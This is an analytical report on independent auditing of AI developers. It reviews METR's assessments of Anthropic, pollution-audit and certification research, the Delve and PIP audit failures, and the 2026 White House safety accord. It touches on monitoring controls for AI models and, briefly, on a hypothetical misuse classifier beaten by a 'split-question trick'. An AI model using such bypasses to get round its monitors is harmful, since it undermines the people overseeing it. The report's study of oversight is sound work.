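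METR's first four reviews belong at level 1. They lasted weeks or a few months, covered particular models and dangers, and depended largely on what Anthropic wrote or said. The checklist and the attempted interviews in 2025 were steps towards level 2, but a single interview is a weak check. The October 2026 review ranks at the bottom of level 1 for access, though it included some of METR's sharpest criticism.

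The November assessment comes closer to level 2, because METR spent much longer inside the company and analysed internal data itself. But the assessment examined the pace of Anthropic's research, not whether controls across the company worked. The embedded team could reach level 2 if it examines those controls and chooses its own evidence. It wouldn't reach level 3 just by staying longer, because it would still depend on Anthropic's systems for all the relevant information.

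Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire once the systems or assumptions behind them change. METR's reviews show why dating a report isn't enough. In its spring review of Opus 4.6, METR had to point out that its findings didn't apply to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. The October review covered models as they stood in July, and METR had already evaluated Mythos 5.1 by the time the review was published.

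When a finding expires should depend on the reason for it. If a reviewer thinks risk is low because a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, the finding should lapse when a more capable model arrives. If the finding relies on monitoring, it should lapse after any change that would require a retest, such as a new way to access the model, and after a fixed period even if nothing seems to have changed.

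### METR's independence and authority

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it isn't meaningfully independent, doesn't have enough staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges thinks the comparison with bank supervisors is so misleading that it looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

Much of the evidence about METR's independence comes from METR itself. Gyges quotes its disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic if the rules for accountants applied.

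METR has a fairly good answer to the concern about money, because it took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment and so had no audit fee to lose. Anthropic did supply free tokens, the units companies use to measure model usage, and METR used them mostly to analyse data. But METR also acknowledges that several companies it has worked with provide access and tokens that it uses in its wider research. Because METR studies frontier models, it would suffer if their makers cut off its access, even with no fee at stake.

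METR can cite its record and changing terms in response to concerns about editorial control. In 2025, it regarded a check for confidential information as reasonable, given what it had seen, and reported that the check had changed neither its conclusions nor its tone. In March 2026, it disclosed Anthropic's general veto and said it wanted to limit such checks to redactions. By November, it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material, which makes heavy redaction hard to conceal but doesn't prevent it.

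METR has also published findings that a captured reviewer would probably have left out, including the miscounted survey answer. This is decent evidence against crude bias, but weaker evidence that reviewers don't give people they know and like the benefit of the doubt on close calls. Several of METR's conclusions were close calls, or at least depended on judgement, so a second reviewer with the same access but different ties would be a better safeguard than more disclosure by METR.

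The complaint that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. METR can't fine Anthropic, stop a release or insist on seeing a document. Bank supervisors work for a government that can do such things, and a bank can't ask them to leave. METR's agreements with the company it reviews set the terms for access and publication.

METR's reviews have influenced Anthropic's reports. A draft of METR's first review listed 23 issues, and the published version listed 12, partly because Anthropic had corrected its report. In March, Anthropic's revisions led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones. But most of these corrections improved the written argument, and a company can quickly fix a badly worded claim about monitoring without doing any more monitoring.

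METR's rating scale includes a grade for an issue severe enough that METR significantly disagrees with a report's main conclusion. METR didn't use that grade in its first three reviews, and in the two since then it has again agreed that the risk was low. Nobody has yet seen how Anthropic would treat METR's access or right to publish if METR concluded that the risk was high.

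## Whether certification changes conduct

Auditors depended on the companies they review long before AI, and economists have tested a remedy. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed who chose industrial plants' pollution auditors, who paid them and who checked their work. The researchers measured how honestly the auditors reported and how much the plants polluted.

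The experiment is unusually good evidence because plants were chosen at random to move to the new system. But every plant had to be audited, so the experiment compares two ways of auditing and can't show the effect of auditing itself. Most of the evidence on certificates comes from a weaker method, comparing firms that sought a certificate with firms that didn't.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

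Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to file a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and water, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors must have technical qualifications, can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose their licence for inaccurate reports. A plant that files no audit risks closure.

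Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but taking the required measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors were apparently skipping some measurements and making up the results.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system for 2009 and 2010.

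| | Ordinary system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
| Who checks the readings | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which repeat a random 20% of readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From 2010, 52,500 rupees per audit for the more accurate half of auditors, 40,000 for the next quarter and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter |

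Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants in the ordinary system, without telling the auditors. The researchers could therefore compare an auditor's reported reading with an independent measurement of the same pollutant at the same plant, taken at nearly the same time.

Auditors in the ordinary system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot from a plant's boiler, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Auditors also reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the re-checks found 19% in that range. An auditor who invents a number has good reason to pick one in that range, because it passes without looking suspiciously good.

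Across all pollutants, auditors in the ordinary system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors under the new system reported 39% of particulate readings as just inside the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to pass under the new one. The same firms that shaded the truth for clients under the old system were reporting truthfully under the new one, which helps rule out the explanation that honest auditors had volunteered for the new system.

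### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, and for one common measure of organic waste in water it was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water got no further treatment. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would therefore be about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30.

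Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. A few very dirty plants in the ordinary system account for part of the estimate, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The researchers think those readings are genuine, because the plants had histories of violations and their other samples were also bad.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants had cleaned up, but plants only somewhat over the limit had not. This matches how the regulator behaved. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power more than 70% of the time. For plants less than 1.5 times over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Honest audits seem to have changed conduct only where the plant expected the regulator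 to act on them.

### Four changes at once

The Gujarat experiment can't show the effect of any single change, such as paying auditors from a central fund, although people who want to reform auditing often cite it that way. Every plant in the new system received the whole package. Testing every combination of the four changes would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each, too few plants per group to give a clear answer.

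Some of the changes probably wouldn't work alone. If a central fund paid the auditors but plants still chose them, auditors known for leniency would still get more work. If auditors received higher fees but nobody re-checked their readings, they could go on inventing numbers.

There are some hints about the separate effects of the bonus and the re-checks. Auditors were paid for accuracy only from the second year, when the pollution they reported at plants in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. This suggests the bonus mattered, although the comparison can't separate it from anything else that changed for those plants at the start of 2010. There is also tentative evidence that re-checks mattered, because audit firms reported more accurately on plants in the ordinary system after one of their clients had received a surprise visit.

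The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that auditors and re-checkers might eventually have started to collude. They estimate the cost of the package at about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, the benefit at $7,300.

### Why certified firms may look better than they are

Firms choose whether to seek a certificate, and those that do may already differ from the rest, which is called selection. Suppose a region has 40 well-run factories that each emit 50 tonnes of a pollutant a year and 60 badly run ones that each emit 100. If 30 of the well-run factories and 10 of the badly run ones become certified, certified factories emit 62.5 tonnes on average and uncertified ones about 92. The certified average is almost a third lower, even though certification did not change any factory's emissions.

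Certification can also look less effective than it is if poor performers are more likely to seek it. Nemati, Zheng and Hu suggest in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance* that heavy polluters may seek certification to reduce public pressure and attract fewer inspections.

Comparing how much each firm's emissions changed, instead of how much it emits, removes differences between firms that stay constant over time, but not the effects of other changes that happen around the time of certification. If a factory hires a new manager who cuts emissions and also applies for a certificate, the cuts will look like an effect of the certificate.

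### Certificates for environmental management

ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001, also certifies a management system rather than a level of performance, so a factory with a poor record can get a certificate if it sets up the system. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, studied more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones did, even though the standard's monitoring and sanctions are weak (the "weak swords" of the title).

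In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash examined how much time each of about 3,700 facilities spent in breach of government regulations. They concluded that certified facilities complied better than they would have without the certificate. They suggested that outside audits discourage deliberate violations while the management system catches accidental ones, but they didn't test this explanation directly.

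Both studies account for each facility's past record and adjust statistically for the decision to seek a certificate. These adjustments help, but they depend on assumptions about why firms seek certificates. The two studies also come from the same researchers and cover similar facilities, so together they are weaker evidence than two independent studies would be.

Nemati and colleagues list seven less encouraging studies, published between 2003 and 2015, that found either no significant effect of ISO 14001 on environmental performance or no relationship between the two. The published version of their own work, *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu, 2019), examined toxic releases from American makers of transport equipment and concluded that encouraging large firms to adopt the standard might be an effective policy.

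Researchers have used instrumental variables to estimate whether certification reduces a firm's pollution. This method requires something that makes a firm more likely to get certified but doesn't affect its pollution in any other way. For example, Ford has required its suppliers to get certified, so a researcher might compare Ford's suppliers with similar firms that sell to someone else. But if Ford also pressed its suppliers to use cleaner paint, the researcher would mistake the effect of the paint for an effect of certification, and the data alone can't rule this out.

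Certification may reduce pollution at firms that aren't certified. Under Mexico's Clean Industry Program, the authorities seem to have used certificates to decide which plants to inspect. Remote measurements of air quality suggest that certified plants barely changed their emissions, but that total emissions fell because inspectors could concentrate on the other plants. This benefit depends on having inspectors and on certificates going mostly to plants that deserve them.

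### Certificates for quality

ISO 9001 is the older standard for quality management. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted it with similar companies that did not, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the companies that survived, sales, employment, payroll and average earnings grew faster at adopters.

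Matching corrects for selection only on differences the researchers can observe. They can pair firms by size and industry, but not easily by ambition or by whether the owner expects to close next year. An owner who expects to close is unlikely to pay for a certificate, so at least some of the difference in survival probably isn't caused by ISO 9001.

The findings on safety are more relevant to risk controls. Injury rates fell slightly at adopters of ISO 9001, but the total cost of injuries did not. A weak effect on safety isn't surprising, because ISO 9001 is about the quality of products and services. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that good management in general will prevent serious harm.

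### When firms don't choose

The selection problem is much smaller when the law or chance decides who takes part. In the 1990s, 14 American states began requiring factories that used toxic chemicals to review their production and develop goals and procedures for reducing risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* compares factories subject to these laws with others, in a sample of just over 31,000, and finds a measurable improvement in environmental performance.

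This is probably the closest match to a mandatory AI management standard, because the states required factories to plan but largely let them decide what the plan contained. But the states chose whether to pass these laws, and those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways. The evidence also comes partly from what factories reported to a public register of toxic releases, and Gujarat is a good reason to be careful with unchecked pollution figures.

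Random inspections offer a cleaner test. California's workplace safety regulator randomly chose workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect, and researchers compared them with similar workplaces it had not inspected. According to Capital & Main, injury claims fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces and compensation costs by 26% over the following four years, with no detectable harm to profits. Injury claims are a better outcome measure than an inspector's own score because they come from people who got hurt.

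These were government inspections, so they don't show that a private certificate would do the same. An inspector looks for particular hazards and can order an employer to fix them, while a management-system auditor mostly checks whether the employer has a way of looking for hazards.

### Certified firms that don't follow the standard

The results may be mixed partly because firms with the same certificate apply the standard very differently. Boiral (2007) studied nine organisations certified to ISO 14001 and found a gap between what managers said about the environmental management system and what people did. Each organisation had adapted the standard to its own aims and constraints. Nine cases are too few to establish how common this is, but they show how an organisation can pass its audits while its staff treat the system largely as paperwork.

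A firm may want a certificate because customers ask for it, and the cheapest way to get one is to produce the required documents and change as little else as possible. Researchers call this decoupling. Comparisons of certified facilities suggest that decoupling matters, because a facility's environmental performance after certification depended on how well it put ISO 14001 into practice.

Decoupling also changes how to read an average. Suppose half of all certified plants follow the standard and cut their emissions by 10%, while the other half file the paperwork and cut nothing. A study of all certified plants would find an average reduction of 5%, even though no plant cut its emissions by that amount. A customer choosing between two certified plants could not tell from the average whether either one had cut its emissions.

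At Larkspur, decoupling could mean that a weekly review of the misuse classifier's alarms is recorded in the minutes but takes only thirty seconds. An auditor would find the problem by redoing some of the reviews, but not by reading the minutes.

### What auditors report, and who is asking

Auditors also differ in how many violations they report. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried out all of them between 2004 and 2009, mostly for multinational brands checking on their suppliers. The average audit reported 6.5 violations, such as blocked exits or unpaid wages. The table shows how that number varied with the auditors and who paid them.

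| Feature of the audit | Change in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| At least one auditor has audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The best-trained auditor has taken seven more training courses | About 1 more |
| The team is all women, instead of all men | 0.35 more |
| The team is mixed, instead of all men | Nearly 0.5 more |
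| The audit is unannounced | 0.2 more, which could be chance |

Experienced teams also reported more violations, although each extra year of experience added less. Having an auditor with a postgraduate degree made no clear difference, so training in how to audit seems more useful than general education.

Short and colleagues dealt with selection by comparing each factory with itself at different times, so a factory that is always dangerous can't distort the results. The auditing company assigned staff mainly by language and availability, so it probably wasn't sending certain auditors to the worst factories. Buyers usually decided who would pay for an audit, and interviews suggested that they didn't base the decision on a factory's record.

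But nobody re-inspected these factories to check the auditors' work, which the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, so when auditors reported fewer violations, the factory may have had fewer or the auditors may have missed some. For example, each successive audit of a factory tended to report fewer violations than the last, which could mean that managers were fixing problems or getting better at hiding them.

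The effect of who pays looks small compared with the 80% fall in false reports in Gujarat. The two figures measure different things, and the effect of who pays would look small even if auditors missed most violations for every client. Even so, the comparison is a reason to doubt that changing who pays would be enough without re-checks.

In a separate working paper, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that audited suppliers improved more when they faced a greater risk of exposure and when their buyers were more sensitive to it. Suppliers also improved more when auditors were highly trained or monitoring was cooperative, especially when both were true. The finding about training is fairly convincing because trained auditors report more violations, so laxer auditing is unlikely to explain the improvement.

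### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat experiment depended on measuring the same smoke twice. Some AI controls can also be measured twice, although the harm they are meant to prevent cannot. A second team could count how many of Larkspur's March conversations had a classifier verdict, or repeat a random fifth of an auditor's attacks on the product. Larkspur would have to keep the tested version available, because an update between the two tests could otherwise explain a difference in the results.

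It would also be worth checking AI test results for scores clustered just inside the limit. If a standard required a catch rate of at least 95% and most certified products scored between 95% and 96%, customers should be suspicious. Testers might have invented the scores, or companies might have honestly repaired their classifiers until they passed and then stopped. The researchers in Gujarat needed the re-checks to distinguish between these explanations. At present, nobody can look for this pattern under ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1, because neither sets a pass mark for the catch rate.

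Information security is more similar to AI than factory pollution is, and it has its own management standard, ISO/IEC 27001. Judging that standard by counting security breaches would be difficult, however, because a certified firm that keeps better logs may discover more of them. Firms with the most valuable data also have the most reason to seek a certificate, and they attract the most attackers. Both effects could hide the benefits of certification, while firms that conceal breaches to protect their certificates would make certification look more effective than it is. A more informative test would have outsiders attack certified and uncertified firms in the same way and compare how often they get in.

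AI certificates are new, and even ISO/IEC 42001 dates only from 2023. By contrast, ISO 14001 was nine years old and had spread to tens of thousands of facilities when Potoski and Prakash published their two studies of American plants.

Researchers needn't wait that long if a certifier cooperates. A certifier with more applicants than it can audit in a year could choose at random which companies to certify this year and which to certify next year. Outside testers would attack both groups' products before and after the first group was certified, using tests that neither the companies nor the certifier had seen. With about 200 companies, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, nearly twice the fall in pollution in Gujarat. Enough companies probably sell customer service agents for such a study.

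Too few companies build the most advanced models for a study comparing them to detect an effect like the one on pollution in Gujarat. That result came from roughly 200 plants, and the effect was about twice its standard error, the typical size of an error due to chance. With 12 companies, the number whose safety frameworks Stelling and colleagues graded, the standard error would be about four times larger. An effect of the same size would then be half the standard error, too small to distinguish from chance. Researchers will have to rely on experiments within a company, such as randomly choosing which products or weeks an auditor re-checks.

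The dirtiest plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution because the regulator could cut off their electricity. An honest auditor's report on Larkspur's classifier would put similar pressure on Larkspur only if someone was prepared to act on it, as California might under SB 53. If the report went only to a certifier, the worst penalty would be the loss of a voluntary certificate, and how much that mattered would depend on Larkspur's customers.

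## Failed audits and the rules on who may audit

An audit can fail because the auditor signs off on tests that nobody did. In 2026 anonymous customers of Delve, an American start-up that sells compliance software, alleged this kind of failure, and their allegations remain unproven. An audit can also fail when the auditor does every required test but the company hides the problem somewhere else. This happened at Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, and courts have spent years deciding how much its certifier is to blame.

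### The allegations against Delve

Delve's software collects the documents and records that a company needs for a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. Only an accounting firm may issue a SOC 2 report, so Delve can't issue one itself. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) says that the software also supplied invented evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place, and that accounting firms signed conclusions Delve had drafted. DeepDelver is the pen name of a group of people who say they worked for Delve's clients. They began investigating after several hundred clients were told by email that a publicly accessible spreadsheet had exposed their audit reports.

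IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak contained nearly identical text, including the same grammatical errors. The auditor's conclusions were identical in all 259 Type 2 reports, which cover a period of time, and included the same sentence with a missing word.

Shared text doesn't prove fraud, and its significance depends on which part of the report it is in.

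| Part of a SOC 2 report | Who should write it | What identical text would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | The accountant | Very little, since accountants use standard wording |
| Management's claim | The company | Very little, since companies often use a template |
| Description of the system | The company, perhaps with a software vendor's help | Carelessness at least, since two companies rarely run the same system |
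| Tests and results | The accountant | Possibly that nobody designed tests for this client |

If the leaked files are genuine, the figures are good evidence that the reports came from a common template. They don't show whether anyone tested the controls, because an accountant could test them honestly and then paste the results into a badly written template. An investigator would need the working papers to find out which records the accountants asked for and when.

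The allegation about timing would be more damaging if true. IANS reports the claim that someone wrote the auditors' conclusions before the observation periods had ended. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, reports a stronger version, in which draft reports contained conclusions before clients had submitted any evidence. Suppose a report on Larkspur covers April to December, and a draft from June concludes that managers reviewed access rights every quarter, which nobody could have known yet. The explanation could be innocent, since an accountant might draft the expected wording and correct it if the tests go badly. The working papers should show whether the accountants ever made such corrections.

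DeepDelver also describes buying the product, whose quoted price fell from $15,000 to $6,000 after the buyer mentioned a competitor. The lower price included ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a client's systems. Even if the two audits cost nothing, $6,000 would pay the specialists $30 an hour. DeepDelver says the buyer received only an automated scan.

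According to the same account, DeepDelver's company knew that the ready-made policies were inaccurate and adopted them anyway, because rewriting them would have taken a week. It also won business with a public web page listing security measures it didn't have. The accusers are somewhat more believable because these admissions embarrass them too. The admissions also suggest that a bad audit can suit the company that buys it, at least until someone finds out.

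Delve denies the allegations. According to IANS, the company says it doesn't issue compliance reports, independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and the supposedly pre-filled evidence was standard templates. DeepDelver alleges that nearly all clients went to two audit firms. Delve says customers can choose their own auditor and the firms in its network are widely used.

On 21 May 2026, Chio still described the allegations as unproven. Neither Chio nor IANS reports a finding by a court, a regulator or a professional body. Chio runs a company that sells software for checking suppliers, so its business benefits from doubts about SOC 2. The article also calls Delve an auditor in places, although the dispute is over whether Delve did the auditors' work.

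The AICPA's concerns about cheap audits went well beyond one vendor. In the same month, it warned peer reviewers about firms that use identical tests for different clients, a pattern similar to the one DeepDelver alleges. The warning means that the profession's own body considered the problem real enough to change how reviewers look for it, but it isn't a finding against Delve or the firms its customers used.

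A customer who receives a suspicious report can act without waiting for an investigation. IANS suggests that companies pick five to ten of their own security claims at random and check that each has current evidence. If three in ten claims were false, checking five would turn up at least one false claim 83% of the time, and checking ten would do so 97% of the time.

### What PIP's certifier did not inspect

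PIP's implants needed a CE mark, the sign that a product meets European requirements. To get one for this kind of medical device, a manufacturer had to hire a "notified body", a private certifier approved by a government. PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland in 1997. The law offered several routes to certification, and PIP took one in which the certifier assessed PIP's quality system and the file describing the implant's design.

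PIP's design file named an approved medical silicone, but the company filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel that it mixed itself from industrial silicone. The French medical devices agency received reports of unusually frequent ruptures, and in March 2010 its inspectors visited the factory and found the unapproved material. By then several hundred thousand women around the world had PIP implants.

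TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017). It announced every visit and never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested. French investigators later learned that PIP's staff used the advance notice to hide the unapproved gel and the paperwork for it.

Either omitted check would probably have exposed the fraud. If three-quarters of the implants contained the wrong gel, a laboratory that tested three implants, bought at random from hospitals, would have had a 98% chance of finding at least one bad implant (1 − 0.25^3). Checking the invoices would have cost even less. A factory that sells 1,000 implants with 300 grams of gel in each needs 300 kilograms of gel. If it bought only 100 kilograms of the approved kind, about two-thirds of the gel must have come from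 somewhere else.

Larkspur's auditor could check the misuse classifier in a similar way. Running a classifier costs money, so the computing bill should rise and fall with the number of conversations. If the bill dropped for nine days in March while traffic surged, that would reveal the outage, and the evidence would come from a supplier with no reason to hide it.

### What the courts and regulators changed

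A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of aggravated fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison. It was much harder to decide whether the certifier was also at fault. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it and that its job had been to assess the quality system, not the implants.

The Court of Justice largely accepted this reading of the law as it then stood. It held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if evidence suggested that a device might not comply, the body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court left the question of whether patients could claim damages to each country's law.

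National courts then reached different results. Germany's highest civil court rejected the patient's claim in *Schmitt* in 2017, but in another case in 2020 it accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. In France, lower courts disagreed for years. In 2021, more than a decade after the inspectors' visit, the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

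In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies visit medical device manufacturers without warning at least once every three years, test samples, and compare the quantity of approved raw material with the number of finished products. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made surprise visits with product testing compulsory at least once every five years. It also set a general rule that nobody should be lead auditor for the same manufacturer for more than three consecutive years.

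Too few notified bodies qualified under the stricter system in time to recertify all the devices already on the market, and in 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines by several years. AI auditing could easily face the same shortage, since few people are qualified both to attack a frontier model and to judge a company's records.

### Four ways to depend on the client

PIP chose and paid its certifier, chose the certification route that determined what the certifier would inspect, and supplied the evidence. If the allegations against Delve are true, its customers had most of the same powers, and Delve, a software vendor, exercised some of them on the customers' behalf.

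An auditor paid by its client has a reason to be lenient, and a client that chooses its auditor can reward leniency with another contract. A company that sets the audit's scope can keep a problem out of an honest auditor's sight. It can also mislead an auditor who looks in the right place, because it supplies the evidence. TÜV Rheinland could have been honest and still have missed the gel, so a remedy aimed only at dishonest auditors wouldn't have been enough.

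The people who rely on an audit usually have none of these powers. PIP's patients had no contract with TÜV Rheinland, and a company that reads its supplier's SOC 2 report normally didn't hire the accountant who wrote it. In comments on AI accountability filed with the NTIA, a US government agency, Mozilla argued that audits need the right incentives and enough independence and access to give some assurance that companies aren't "audit-washing", or using audits to look responsible without being so.

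### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The two-page accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it morally binding, but according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the White House announced no way of enforcing it.

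The companies made four commitments, which *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) quotes at length. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed with the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

| Commitment in September | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|
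| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls operate as intended and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls operate as intended | Hire one by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work |
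| An independent board committee that oversees the work and receives reports from the teams and auditors | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

This improves on the White House commitments of 2023 because the companies now promise to hire outside auditors, and anyone can check in January whether each has done so. The structure is also sensible. It resembles the system for company accounts, in which managers run the controls, internal auditors and then outside auditors check them, and a board committee hears from all three.

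But an auditor who assesses whether controls are "operating as intended" is testing only operating effectiveness, and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Larkspur's classifier could pass such an assessment despite the split-question trick. Under the White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the company will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". That is a different job, and an auditor could do either one without doing the other.

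Companies must hire an auditor a month before they must have minimum standards for their controls, so the auditor may start with nothing definite to check against. A company might then ask the auditor to help write the standards, and the auditor would later be judging its own work. Because the standards are internal to each company, all six companies could also pass their audits while following quite different rules.

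Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that the accord names no auditors. The accord also doesn't define who qualifies, so "auditor or evaluator" could mean a large accounting firm, a non-profit such as METR, or a new consultancy. The commitments don't guarantee the auditor access to records, and the auditor's reports go to the board, with no promise to publish them. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so they could still fill these gaps, but they would then be writing the rules for their own auditors.

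### Criticism from firms that sell audits

Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, calls the missing definitions a critical gap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigour. An evaluator might agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report, which customers could mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. If the evaluator had also helped design the controls, its objectivity would be in doubt.

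Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of the assessors' work. Desai also argues that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each have skills the other group needs, and that neither is automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system. The evidence on SOC 2 and on attack tests fits this argument, because the two tend to miss different failures.

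Patrick Sullivan, a vice-president at the audit firm A-LIGN, also wants rules for auditors. According to the summary of his article, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a credible market protects the public and also protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. If a careful audit costs $40,000, a careless one costs $6,000, and the two reports look alike, a buyer who only needs a report will choose the cheaper one. Careful firms must then cut corners or lose clients.

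Both firms would gain from the rules their executives want. Schellman sells the services discussed in the Fortune article, as the article discloses. Desai calls the joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC a promising step, and Schellman was the first firm AIUC accredited to audit against its standard. A-LIGN sells SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 audits, and Sullivan leads the working group that wrote a "body of knowledge" for AI auditors, according to A-LIGN's *The Seville Declaration on the Professionalisation of AI Auditing* (2025). People who help define a profession's qualifications can make them necessary or turn them into a barrier to newcomers.

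Their diagnosis is still right, as anyone can confirm by reading the accord. Their commercial interest matters more for the remedies, because qualifications and disclosure would leave the developer free to choose and pay its auditor, and established audit firms make their money from that arrangement.

### Comparing the remedies

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) criticized lawmakers for often setting some rules on auditor independence but saying much less about how to do an audit. The paper predates most current AI schemes, but its criticism applies even more strongly to the accord, which requires independence without explaining it.

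The table compares eight remedies by what each would probably have done at PIP.

| Remedy | Would it have exposed the gel? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | No, since a government had already approved the certifier | Checks procedures more than results |
| Peer review | Probably not, since the hidden records weren't in the certifier's files | Depends on what the first auditor kept |
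| Conflict rules | Probably not, since PIP could deceive an auditor with no conflicts | Often allow the audited company to pay |
| Rotation | Perhaps, if a new auditor had asked for invoices | Loses knowledge of the client |
| Central payment | Perhaps, by removing a reason not to look harder | Someone has to run the fund |
| Unannounced visits | Probably, especially with product tests | Little use if the auditor only reads documents |
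| Liability | Only if fear of lawsuits had made the certifier more suspicious | Works slowly and may come too late |
| Re-inspection by a public body | Yes, since public inspectors did find it | Needs money, skill and political support |

Accreditation is most useful against firms that lack basic competence or don't do the work at all. It depends on the accreditor's information, though, and an accreditor who watches one well-prepared audit learns little about the others. The skills an AI auditor needs also keep changing. Krywko (2026) reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so an auditor who qualified two years ago may not know how people attack today's models.

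Peer review would be better at finding copied reports. If 493 of 494 reports share their text, a reviewer who picks two at random has a 99.6% chance of seeing the same text in both. This works only if the reviewer compares files, so the AICPA's advice to look beyond a single engagement matters. In the AICPA's programme, a firm normally chooses and pays its own reviewer, so the review has some of the same weaknesses as the audit.

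The EU's Digital Services Act already has detailed conflict-of-interest rules for auditors. A firm that audits a very large online platform can't have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The accord's signatories could adopt these rules now. The rules would stop an auditor from helping to write the standards it later applies, but a company could still drop an auditor it found too strict.

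Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a listed company's audit committee, made up of independent directors, appoints, pays and oversees the outside auditor, so managers can't dismiss an auditor who annoys them. The accord already calls for an independent board committee, but its stated role is to oversee the auditors and receive their reports. Giving the committee the power to hire and fire the auditors would be a simple change and cost almost nothing. It would reduce the auditors' dependence on the company but not end it, because the directors would still work for the company.

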